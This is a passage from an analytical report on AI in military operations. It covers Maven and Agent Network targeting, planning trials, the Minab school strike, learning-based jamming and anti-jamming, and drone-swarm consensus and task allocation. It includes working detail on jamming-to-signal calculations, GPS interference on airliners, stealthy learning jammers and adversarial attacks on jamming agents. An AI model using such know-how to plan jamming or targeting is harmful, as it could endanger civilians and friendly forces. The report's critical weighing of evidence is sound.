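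Designers can reduce these effects by recording the origin of every item so that the agent counts each observation once, fixing the number of looks in advance, and making the agent report negative results. They can also reserve some sensor time for places the agent rates as low priority, but each find would take a lot of that time. A random search of the unflagged vehicles would examine about 1,900 for each launcher it found. Another option is a separate agent that builds the case for the innocent explanation, although it may share the first agent's errors if it runs on the same model and uses the same records.

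### Merging, ranking and presenting options

Before merging reports, software has to decide which ones describe the same object. A radar track and a photograph taken five minutes later may show one truck or two. If the software mistakes two trucks for one, the merged data omits a truck and makes the other appear to have been detected by both sensors.

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented fielded example of these later steps. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-integration company. According to CSIS, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. A user can select the box, see which aircraft or weapons are in range and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options, and the user can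 order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work previously required eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

Ranking combines the probability that a target is genuine with its military value and the ease of reaching it. For example, one contact may be 32% likely to be a launcher and another 96% likely to be a truck carrying radios. If the planner values a launcher five times as much as the truck, multiplying value by probability gives the doubtful contact a score of 1.6 and the near-certain one 0.96. The doubtful contact ranks first unless the score includes the harm from a mistake. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell why that contact is first, so the display should show the probability and the evidence separately.

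Large language models came to Maven later. CSIS describes assistants that answer questions in ordinary language, work with uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to CSIS, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports an anonymous official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Maven is therefore a large decision support system that includes some agents, and most of its targeting functions would work without a language model.

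The most impressive figure for Maven's productivity comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The reduction in staff is probably real and large, but the comparison is between exercises and a war, and it concerns the speed of the work more than how often the targets were correct.

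### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as the second of its Pace-Setting Projects. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the network's agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders "within seconds". Maven usually acts only after a user selects a detection, whereas these agents would search and present options without a request.

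The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. MeriTalk reports that the project will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that units would draw agents from a common network instead of building their own tools. The participating companies include established AI developers and newer suppliers, but neither Edwards nor MeriTalk names them.

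Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". In a statement published the same day, a Pentagon official went further, saying the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The statement appeared in a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, on revised targeting doctrine under which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. The assurance therefore describes current practice more than a lasting limit. It also depends on what "select" means, because agents that show a commander three targets from thousands of records have already excluded other possible targets.

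The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation of Agent Network. As of December 2026, it appears to have published no results from either, and no account of how a commander used the options. The programme has launched, but its performance is therefore unknown, and "within seconds" is a claim about its design.

### Claims for faster planning

A target option is part of a larger plan, which also has to account for fuel, weapons, routes and the opponent's response. Scale AI says that a plan for a whole theatre can take two years, and that staffs often drop computer modelling first in a crisis because only a few specialists can run the simulators. In the company's prototype, Thunderforge, a planner asks a question in ordinary language, agents set up and run the simulation, and other agents summarise the output and rerun it with different assumptions. Scale AI expects this to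 let staffs validate plans in hours or days instead of weeks or months.

The bottleneck is real, and automating access to existing simulators is a sensible use of agents. But the company's case study reports no measured comparison with a human staff. Thunderforge was in testing at the Pacific and European commands, and Scale AI describes plans that update from live sensor data as "not yet a capability". Tadross and Jonker (2026) write in their summary of *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight. If the simulator models an opponent's reactions incorrectly, thousands of runs can all share that error, and repeating them adds no independent evidence.

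*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), published by CSIS, is the most ambitious proposal for reorganising staffs. It argues that agents can compress decisions "from days to minutes" and allow much smaller headquarters. It compares three designs: a staff in which each section has its own agent, one in which competing teams of agents offer plans to the commander, and an "Adaptive Staff" built around continuous feedback between people and agents. The Adaptive Staff scored highest in three scenarios drawn from Chinese doctrine (a blockade, missile strikes and an island landing). In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen writes that the team tested this approach with several AI models and that it outperformed the alternatives in each case.

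For *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the researchers held three workshops with experienced officers to develop and challenge three staff designs, but the ranking came from asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate descriptions of them. The models' preferences may help in choosing which design to try first, but they do not measure how quickly or how well such a staff would plan. The connections behind the report also matter. On its CSIS page, Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge support from the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, and the page lists Strohmeyer as director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI.

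Better evidence comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which compared software with people on a narrower task. In the second experiment, in 2025, participants planned strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was about 400 times faster per plan, but not all its plans would have worked. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* relays Claude's example of a subtle error, choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. An officer checking ten plausible plans for such errors could easily use up the minutes the software saved.

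The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that the machines produced 30 times more options than the human teams, while the general's figures give a ratio of just over three. The two sources may have counted different things, but the difference is too large to quote either number without an explanation.

The third experiment produced a much stronger result. According to Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, and his team observed no hallucinations (Breaking Defense, 2026). People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* adds that the software took less than a minute while accounting for risk, fuel, time and routes.

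These are initial results from the organisation that ran the trial, and they compare the best software tool with typical human performance. A fair comparison would also include the average tool or the best human team. Even so, the results are good evidence that software can now do this kind of planning faster than people, and sometimes better. They are weaker evidence for the CSIS proposal, because a headquarters also has to decide which targets are worth striking and what to do when the mission changes.

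Trials at the US Army War College suggest that users can miss flaws and omissions in a model's output, a problem that counting viable plans would not reveal. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI product running the GPT-4o language model. Donovan proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. The players adopted it and discovered the flaw 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay". In a separate exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. Because the model worked from the same incomplete material as the students, it did not mention Taiwan either.

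Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Their broader claim that such software cannot reason about unprecedented situations goes well beyond what two exercises can support. The first wargame still shows why planning speed is an incomplete measure. The software delivered its plan at once, but the team nearly lost because of the time it spent following that plan.

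### AI in target production in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said that people still made the final decision on what to strike and when.

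The larger figures in circulation measure different things. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models, spoke of 1,000 recommendations in an hour. These figures describe throughput and do not show how many proposed targets were correct, how many were rejected by officers, or how many of the targets struck on the first day were already on prewar lists. Manson warns that the pace is eroding the military's ability to verify and cross-check.

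The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain. According to CSIS, it powered Maven's language functions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively but that it did not draw up target lists. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the centre of Maven, since it is one part of the system. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* noted in March that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI. The accounts could be compatible if other software detected the targets and Claude summarised or ranked them, but no public record settles this.

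On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account of AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

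The available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school on its own. Semafor's earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed the error to people. This is consistent with the later account if their error included trusting software to make a check that it was not making. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A UN-backed fact-finding mission also examined the strike, but press accounts of its report mention no finding about AI.

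Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports, again citing an anonymous source, that the function has already found some anomalies. Such a check can help only if it searches records outside the database that produced the target. If it had searched only the main database before the Minab strike, it would have found the old military label and missed the analyst's note.

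## Electronic warfare: sensing signals and choosing a response

An electronic warfare system detects a radio or radar signal, classifies it, locates its source, chooses a response and judges whether the response worked. Reconnaissance software follows a similar sequence, but it often has minutes to work on an image, while an electronic warfare system may have only milliseconds, and the opponent can change the signal in reply. Machines have carried out the early steps for decades. Learning software is now starting to choose the response too, but it is usually weakest at judging whether that response worked.

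### From an emission to a response

A drone on a reconnaissance flight may pick up short, regular bursts of radio energy. Its receiver compares the energy in each frequency band with the background noise and reports anything above a threshold. A low threshold catches faint signals but produces more false alarms. Several radars and radios may be transmitting at once, so the software sorts out which pulses belong together and measures their frequency, length and spacing. If these measurements match an entry in a library of known signals, the software identifies the type of emitter.

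A single receiver can measure the direction of the source but not its distance. At 10 kilometres, an error of one degree shifts the estimate sideways by about 175 metres. Two aircraft can estimate the source's position by crossing their bearings. They can also compare the times at which the same pulse reached them to calculate how much farther the source is from one aircraft than from the other. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes that difference by about 30 metres.

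The drone can now respond in several ways, which leave it with very different evidence about the result.

| Response | What it does | What the system can observe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Routes aircraft around the area the emitter covers | Whether they get through, though not always why |
| Change frequency | Moves its own link to a clearer channel | Whether its own messages arrive |
| Jam | Adds noise at the opponent's receiver | Indirect signs, such as repeated messages or silence |
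| Deceive | Sends false echoes, positions or messages | Whether the opponent acts on them, perhaps much later |

Karen Haigh, co-author of a textbook on the subject, explains in her lecture *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) that the method of jamming depends on the target. Jammers try to overpower the transmissions a radio receives from others, but with radar they try to confuse the echoes it receives of its own signal.

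### Why fixed libraries led to learning systems

The traditional library holds responses as well as signals. Engineers study a recorded radar signal in a laboratory, design a countermeasure and load both onto the aircraft before it flies. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told Congress that American aircraft set out with a fixed set of jamming profiles, according to The National Interest. If an F-22 or F-35 detects a signal that is not in its library, it registers the threat as unknown and remains vulnerable to it.

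Identifying radars by matching their signals to a library of recordings worked tolerably well when a radar's circuits fixed its behaviour. A digitally programmable radar can change its frequency, pulse spacing or hopping pattern through software. Rohde & Schwarz, which sells radio test equipment, notes that many of these modes are very unlikely to appear outside a real conflict. Peacetime collection therefore cannot complete the library.

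DARPA began two programmes in response. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) describes the launch of Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which targeted battlefield radios, command networks and the phones that insurgents used to set off roadside bombs. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in 2012 and applied the same idea to radar. DARPA required ARC to isolate an unknown radar among other signals, deduce the threat it poses, create and transmit a countermeasure, and assess the effect from behaviour the aircraft can observe over the air.

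BLADE is now complete. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) reports that in 2016 DARPA and its contractor Lockheed Martin flew a system that, by the contractor's account, countered new radio threats "in minutes, not months". If the claim holds, that would be a large gain over laboratory work, but minutes are still far too long when an unfamiliar radar is already tracking a pilot. Software can choose among prepared responses much faster than it can devise a new one.

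Learning during a mission is also difficult because data is scarce. Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before a system has observed it several times, and that deep neural networks cannot learn from one example on the spot. She proposes training a large network before the mission to extract useful features from signals, freezing it, and retraining only a small final stage in flight. She also recommends building in known physics so that the software has less to learn from data.

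The system must detect that a signal is new before it can learn anything about it. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) describes a detector for a radio receiver under attack. The detector records the energy in each channel over time as a grid, which a neural network converts into a point in an abstract space. Each known jamming strategy occupies a region of that space, with a radius the researchers set from labelled examples. If the point falls inside a region, the detector assigns the signal to that strategy. If it falls outside the nearest region, and two slightly altered copies of the recording give the same result, the detector creates a new class. It can then recognise the strategy when it reappears, even though no engineer has named it, but the system still has to find a response that works.

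### Why jamming moves decisions on board

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so in free space the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Dividing the jammer's received power by the operator's gives the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone:

J/S = (PⱼGⱼ / PₜGₜ) × (Dₜ / Dⱼ)²

P is a transmitter's power, G is its antenna's gain (how strongly it concentrates power towards the drone), and D is its distance from the drone. The subscript j marks the jammer and t the operator's transmitter. If both radiate equal power, and the operator is 10 km from the drone and the jammer 5 km, the ratio is (10 ÷ 5)², or 4. This is 6 decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio.

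The ratio rises steeply as the drone approaches its target. The table shows this ratio for a drone flying straight from its operator towards a jammer 15 km away, with the operator's transmitter and the jammer radiating equal power.

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | J/S | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 km | 0.25 | −6 |
| 7.5 km | 7.5 km | 1 | 0 |
| 10 km | 5 km | 4 | 6 |
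| 14 km | 1 km | 196 | 23 |
| 14.75 km | 0.25 km | 3,481 | 35 |

The operator would need 196 times as much power to restore equality at 14 km, and the stronger signal would also make the operator easier to locate. Hills, buildings and directional antennas make real links depart from the formula. Changing frequency also helps the operator. If the radio can use any of 16 channels of equal width and the jammer spreads its power across all of them, a ratio of 4 falls to 0.25. A jammer that concentrates on one channel keeps the full ratio there, but it has to pick the channel the radio is using.

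Near the target, the remaining options are a physical link, such as the optical fibre that some drones in Ukraine trail behind them, or software that can finish the flight alone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the software option. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that each cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. While the drone is still outside that zone, the pilot finds the target and locks the drone's camera onto it. Onboard software then steers the final approach. At 20 metres a second, a drone crosses 250 metres in about 12 seconds, so it needs very little autonomy to get through.

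CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Units that once needed eight or nine drones for a target often need only one or two. The two claims are roughly consistent, since a 10–20% success rate implies an average of five to ten attempts per hit and a 70–80% rate implies fewer than two.

These figures come from interviews, not from mission records or a controlled trial. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the navigation modules. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled operators already succeed 30–50% of the time, so their success rate would come closer to doubling. Success means hitting within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. The study covers events up to late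 2024, when Ukraine was buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in a year when it built nearly two million drones. Both sides have had time to adapt since then.

A large improvement is still believable, because the software removes the need for a link at the point where, according to the formula, the link is weakest. A person chooses the target and the software only follows it for a few seconds, so this is one of the least agentic forms of autonomy in this field.

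### Choosing a response as a learning problem

Researchers usually describe the choice of response as a problem in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The state is what the system knows about the situation, the actions are the responses it can choose, and the reward is a number that measures how well each action worked.

*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple case. In each time slot, a radio chooses its power and its modulation, which determines how densely it packs data into the signal. A jammer transmits when it senses power above a threshold, which it adjusts according to its last result. More power helps the signal get through noise but is more likely to trigger the jammer. The radio does not know the threshold, so it has to learn from the results of previous slots.

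It keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each state, and updates it after every slot:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The learning rate α controls how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. Suppose the jammer hit the last slot. The radio then lowers its power and gets a message through, which earns a reward of 1. If the old estimate is 2, the best estimate in the next state is 5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 4.5 − 2), or 2.35. The radio becomes slightly more likely to lower its power the next time the jammer hits it.

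A defender can calculate that reward from its own receiver. The radar in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) measures the strength of its echo relative to interference and noise. A jammer cannot calculate its reward this way because its effect occurs inside the opponent's receiver.

*Linear Jamming Bandits* (Schutz, Jakubisin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a 5G link. A base station sends a control message that tells a phone where to find its data. The phone replies with an acknowledgement if it decodes the data and a negative acknowledgement if it fails. If the jamming blocks the control message as well, the phone does not know to reply and sends nothing. The absence of a reply can therefore mean either that the disruption is complete or that the conversation has ended.

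Suppose a jammer starts with a 50% probability that its method works. The channel falls silent 90% of the time if the method works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, so observing silence raises the probability to 75%. But if the opponent reliably changes channel whenever it detects jamming, silence may be 90% likely whether or not the method works, and the probability stays at 50%. A jammer that is rewarded for silence could then keep using a method that only moves the opponent to another working channel.

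Aissou and colleagues built a simulated jammer that infers when its target has detected it. The target receiver switches to frequency hopping when it detects an attack. The jammer has no access to the detector's decision, so it monitors a characteristic pattern in the transmitter's signal, which weakens on the original channel once the transmitter hops away. It learns to balance disruption against the risk of detection. In simulation, the jammer was 33% more effective and 67% stealthier than an earlier learning jammer. The researchers' own detector detected it 20% more often than an older detector did.

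In the simulation, the jammer overhears the receiver's acknowledgements on a separate control channel and perfectly cancels its own transmission while listening. A real jammer may not be able to find or decode the acknowledgements, and its own noise can mask the faint signal it needs to hear. The experiment demonstrates a method for inferring an opponent's state, but the percentages are a poor guide to performance in the field.

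A second experiment, *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026), tests a defense against jamming. A small neural network chooses a drone's next radio channel from 16 while a jammer tries to predict each hop from the one before. Cutting the jamming-to-signal ratio from 1.2 to 0.5 raised the success rate by only 1%. The predictability of the hops mattered far more, which makes sense because a powerful jammer on the wrong channel does little harm. Results against one simple type of jammer cannot support the paper's claim that the system is ready for "real combat conditions", especially when an opponent could use a jammer that also learns.

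An opponent can also exploit the learning process. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes a radar that makes small changes to its pulses to mislead a learning jammer. The researchers trained a model to imitate the jammer from examples of its behaviour, then used the model to find changes that would lead the jammer to make bad decisions, while keeping every pulse within the radar's physical limits. In experiments, the altered pulses disrupted the jammers and improved the radar's detection.

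Nearly all the public evidence in this area comes from simulation. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) explains that its test set consists of simulated jamming signals because real radar engagement data is classified. Some studies are limited even as simulations. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks* (2025) reports results for five drones in an area 120 metres across, all from one training run. Reinforcement learning results can differ considerably between training runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

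### Where language models fit

Language models are too slow for the inner part of this loop, as they are for stabilising a drone. According to Haigh, these systems observe and decide in milliseconds or less, and a single transceiver has more than 1,000 adjustable parameters. The onboard model of Yan and colleagues needs 0.6 seconds for a short reply, during which a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second would send 600.

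Preparation and analysis allow more time. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes how Brazilian Air Force analysts identify radars and command posts in reconnaissance images by comparing features such as antenna layout with technical manuals that can run to hundreds of pages. A language model that searches the manuals and cites the relevant passage could save much of that effort. The pilot study compared people and models on a test of the doctrine and measured the workload of the manual task. It provides a baseline but does not yet show that analysts work better with the software.

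Other researchers train language models on the signals themselves. *MERLIN* (2026) uses more than 35 million signal samples. In its tests, models identify 12 types of radar jamming and nine types of communications jamming, mark which part of a signal the jamming affects, and propose strategies. *PReD* (2026) also includes choosing an anti-jamming strategy among its six tasks. Both test strategy choice with questions and answers, so a good score shows that a proposed strategy matches what the graders expected, not that it would defeat an opponent who responds to it.

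The most plausible arrangement is the layered one that drone designers already use for flight. In *Federated Agentic AI for Wireless Networks* (2026), a small, fast network on each drone chooses among three defenses: changing frequency, exchanging roles between drones or rearranging the links among them. A small language model helps with the reward during training, which steers the network away from random experiments early on. However, the network may learn the wrong preferences from the language model.

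### The DiSCO and Hivemind flight test

The American defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI have tested part of the loop in the air. L3Harris makes DiSCO, a network that collects and merges signal data from many sensors, and Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that flies uncrewed aircraft. In March 2026, L3Harris announced a simulation in which the two programs worked together with real equipment connected, and the flight test followed in July.

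According to L3Harris (2026), several drones carrying a compact receiver and jammer called Deceptor sensed and characterised unknown emissions and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind ran on a Green Wolf, a small uncrewed aircraft with its own detection and jamming equipment, and used the data to route the following drones through a safe zone without human input. Data from a drone that had met a threat could therefore help protect others that had not yet reached it.

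The companies' statement gives no error rates and does not say how many flights, drones or emitters were involved. Nor does it say how the software decided that a zone was safe, or whether the emitters changed their behaviour in reply. The response it describes is avoidance. The aircraft carried jammers, but the statement reports no jamming results, so the test does not show whether the software can handle the hardest part of the loop.

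L3Harris had claimed more in April 2026, after a separate US Army experiment in which drones with Deceptor detected, located and jammed emitters. The company says the jamming neutralised the threats but doesn't say how this was measured. On a test range, an engineer with access to the target's receiver could have checked whether the jamming worked, but a drone over hostile territory would have to infer it. This report classes both systems as tested, based on their makers' accounts.

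### Li Fukai's paper on communications under jamming

Chinese researchers are pursuing similar aims through work on communications. In *‘New form of war’*, Chen reports on a paper published in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 29 April 2026. Li Fukai, an engineer at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, led the team, which included researchers from a national laboratory for radio propagation.

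AI-designed waveforms reduced error rates under strong jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, while throughput rose by nearly 300%, in experiments at China's National University of Defence Technology, according to the full news report carried by The Star. If these are errors in single bits, the chance of an uncorrected 1,000-bit message arriving intact would rise from almost zero to about 90%. The report does not specify how strong the jamming was or whether the jammer adapted, both of which could greatly change the result.

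Li's team also describes software that predicts good frequencies for long-range links hours ahead, and antennas that learn to steer their beams within microseconds. In tests on 5G, a civilian standard, the beam steering produced a gain of more than 25% for users at the edge of a cell. Most of these improvements to particular radio functions need no agent. The agentic part is the team's proposed "self-evolving" network, which would learn continuously and reconfigure itself. The press report presents the work as evidence of China's progress against the United States, but it does not compare the two countries' systems.

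### Unknown signals, friendly forces and civilians

Misidentifying an unfamiliar signal can cause errors in every later step. A classifier that must choose among known types will label a new radar as the type it most resembles, and the system may then apply a countermeasure designed for a different threat. Adding an "unknown" class avoids that error, but the software still needs a rule for how to treat unknown emitters. If it treats them as harmless, it may route aircraft into a radar's coverage, but if it treats them all as threats, an opponent can keep aircraft out of a valley with a few cheap transmitters. Neither rule is safe everywhere, so commanders need to know which one the software follows.

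Jamming can also affect unintended receivers. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming in shared airspace frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Militaries usually guard against this by reserving frequencies for their own side. This is harder when a jammer selects its own channels, particularly if friendly radios are also changing channels to escape interference. Designers could reduce the jammer's reward whenever it uses a reserved frequency, but it might still use one if the gain elsewhere were large enough. A fixed block outside the learning software is more dependable, provided that someone keeps the list of frequencies current. Mistakes can also have wider consequences, since an opponent may interpret jamming as preparation for an attack.

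Civil aviation is vulnerable to jamming because satellite navigation signals are weak. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 km away and radiates the equivalent of roughly 500 watts towards the Earth. By the same free-space formula, the signal from a one-watt jammer 100 km from an airliner would be about 80 times as strong at the aircraft as the satellite's. GPS receivers can recover a signal from beneath stronger noise, within limits, but military jammers can be far more powerful than one watt. An airliner at 10 km altitude also has a line of sight of about 350 km to the ground, so it can pick up interference from a war even when its route is well clear of the fighting.

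In April 2024, GPS interference forced two Finnair flights to turn back from Tartu in Estonia. The airline suspended the route for a month while the airport prepared an approach that did not need GPS. Spoofing (sending false navigation signals) can be worse than jamming because the receiver may keep showing a position that looks normal. False positions can also set off an aircraft's terrain warning, and a crew that has learned to distrust the warning may ignore a real one.

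Ordinary transmitters can cause all of this, and there is no public evidence that learning jammers have played a part. Learning jammers could add to the problem, however, if their reward counts only the opponent's lost messages. Two jamming plans that block the same number of messages would then get the same score, even if one also disrupted an airport. Adding civilian harm to the reward would help only if the jammer could observe that harm, and it would receive no report from an affected airliner 300 km away. People therefore have to set limits on frequency, power and area before the mission.

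## Drone swarms: dividing tasks and moving together

Drones in a swarm have to agree on what is around them, decide which of them does what, and adjust their movements to one another. They do this by exchanging short messages, often only with the nearest aircraft, because range, jamming and limited bandwidth prevent a link between every pair. The mathematics of agreement and task allocation is well understood. Behaviour that drones learn in simulation is more flexible but harder to predict. Language models now offer a way to give the whole swarm an order in ordinary speech.

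### Agreement between neighbours

Suppose four drones are tracking a convoy on a road and estimate that it is 2, 4, 6 and 12 km from a bridge. In the basic consensus method, each drone repeatedly moves its estimate part of the way towards those of its neighbours:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is drone i's estimate after k exchanges, aᵢⱼ is 1 if drones i and j share a link and 0 if they don't, and ε sets the size of each step. If the drones form a line and ε is 0.25, the first exchange changes the estimates to 2.5, 4, 7 and 10.5 km. The average remains 6 km, and further exchanges bring all four estimates to it. If ε is too large, the estimates overshoot and may never settle.

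The speed depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, λ₂. To find it, engineers write the network as a matrix, with each drone's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every pair that shares a link. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is always zero, and λ₂ is the second smallest. If the step ε is small enough, the most persistent part of the disagreement shrinks by a factor of 1 − ελ₂ in each exchange. The table uses ε = 0.25.

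| Links among four drones | Number of links | λ₂ | Exchanges until at most 1% of the disagreement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Star around one drone | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Line | 3 | 0.59 | 30 |
| Line with the middle link cut | 2 | 0 | Never |

In the last case, one pair settles on 3 km and the other on 9 km. The drones within each pair agree exactly, so a drone that only compares its estimate with its neighbours' will not detect a problem. It also needs to track which drones it has heard from recently.

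Long chains are very slow. For 100 drones in a line, λ₂ is about 0.001, and the same calculation gives roughly 19,000 exchanges, or half an hour at ten a second. Linking every pair would take 4,950 links, so a few long-range links across the group are usually a better use of limited bandwidth.

Plain averaging is also vulnerable to one bad estimate. Without the 12 km reading, the average would have been 4 km. If the fourth drone is faulty and keeps transmitting 12 km, the other three will all eventually drift to 12 km. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for a member that sends arbitrary or contradictory messages, and have designed methods that limit its influence. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that, without signed messages, a group can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine, so a group of four drones can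 tolerate one.

The consensus equation also helps drones move together. If x is a drone's velocity instead of its estimate of a convoy's position, the group gradually takes up a common speed and direction. In 1987, the computer animator Craig Reynolds combined velocity matching with two other rules, staying near neighbours and keeping a minimum distance from them, to animate convincing flocks. To hold a formation, drones can agree on a moving centre point while each keeps its own offset from it. Collision avoidance has to override all of these rules, because two drones that agree on a destination may otherwise collide when they reach it.

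### Dividing the tasks

Drones that agree on the situation still need a way to decide which of them should act. Suppose drones A and B can each photograph one place, and their software scores the options by distance, remaining fuel and camera quality.

| | Bridge | Road junction |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 6 |
| Drone B | 8 | 3 |

A greedy method picks the highest number first. It sends A to the bridge for 9, which leaves B with the junction for 3, a total of 12. Swapping them gives 6 + 8, or 14, because A loses 3 but B gains 5.

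An auction can find the better assignment by giving each task a price, which is only a number used in the calculation. Both drones first bid for the bridge, so its price rises while the junction's stays at zero. Once the bridge's price passes 3, A does better at the junction. B keeps the bridge, which remains its better option until the price reaches 5. Dimitri Bertsekas, who introduced this kind of algorithm in 1979, proved that the total falls short of the best possible by no more than the number of drones times the smallest bid increment.

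In its simplest form, the auction needs one computer to collect the bids, and every drone needs a route to it. Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How removed the auctioneer in their consensus-based bundle algorithm, published in 2009. It also lets each drone take several tasks:

1. Each drone builds a bundle by adding, one at a time, the task that raises its score most, given the tasks already in the bundle. It records its bid for each.
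2. Neighbours exchange lists of the highest bid they know of for every task and the drone that made it.
3. A drone that finds a higher bid than its own gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later scores on the assumption that it would already be at the earlier place.
4. The drones rebuild their bundles and repeat the exchange until the lists stop changing.

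In the example, with one task each, this algorithm ends at a total of 12. A wins the bridge because its bid of 9 beats B's 8, and there is no rising price to make A reconsider. The algorithm guarantees at least half the best possible total, provided that a task never adds more to a drone's score when the drone already holds other tasks. In return, the drones get a conflict-free plan without a central computer, as long as messages can pass from one to another through the group.

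If the group splits, both halves may send a drone to the bridge. Tasks can also be duplicated when a drone seems lost, because the others can detect a loss only by the drone's silence. They might reopen its tasks after, say, ten seconds without a message. A shorter wait creates duplicates whenever jamming briefly interrupts a link, and a longer one leaves a lost drone's tasks undone for longer. A duplicate wastes a flight in reconnaissance but can matter much more in a strike.

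Neither method can correct a bad score. If the score gives too much weight to speed, the drones will choose the nearest places over the important ones.

### Behaviour learned in simulation

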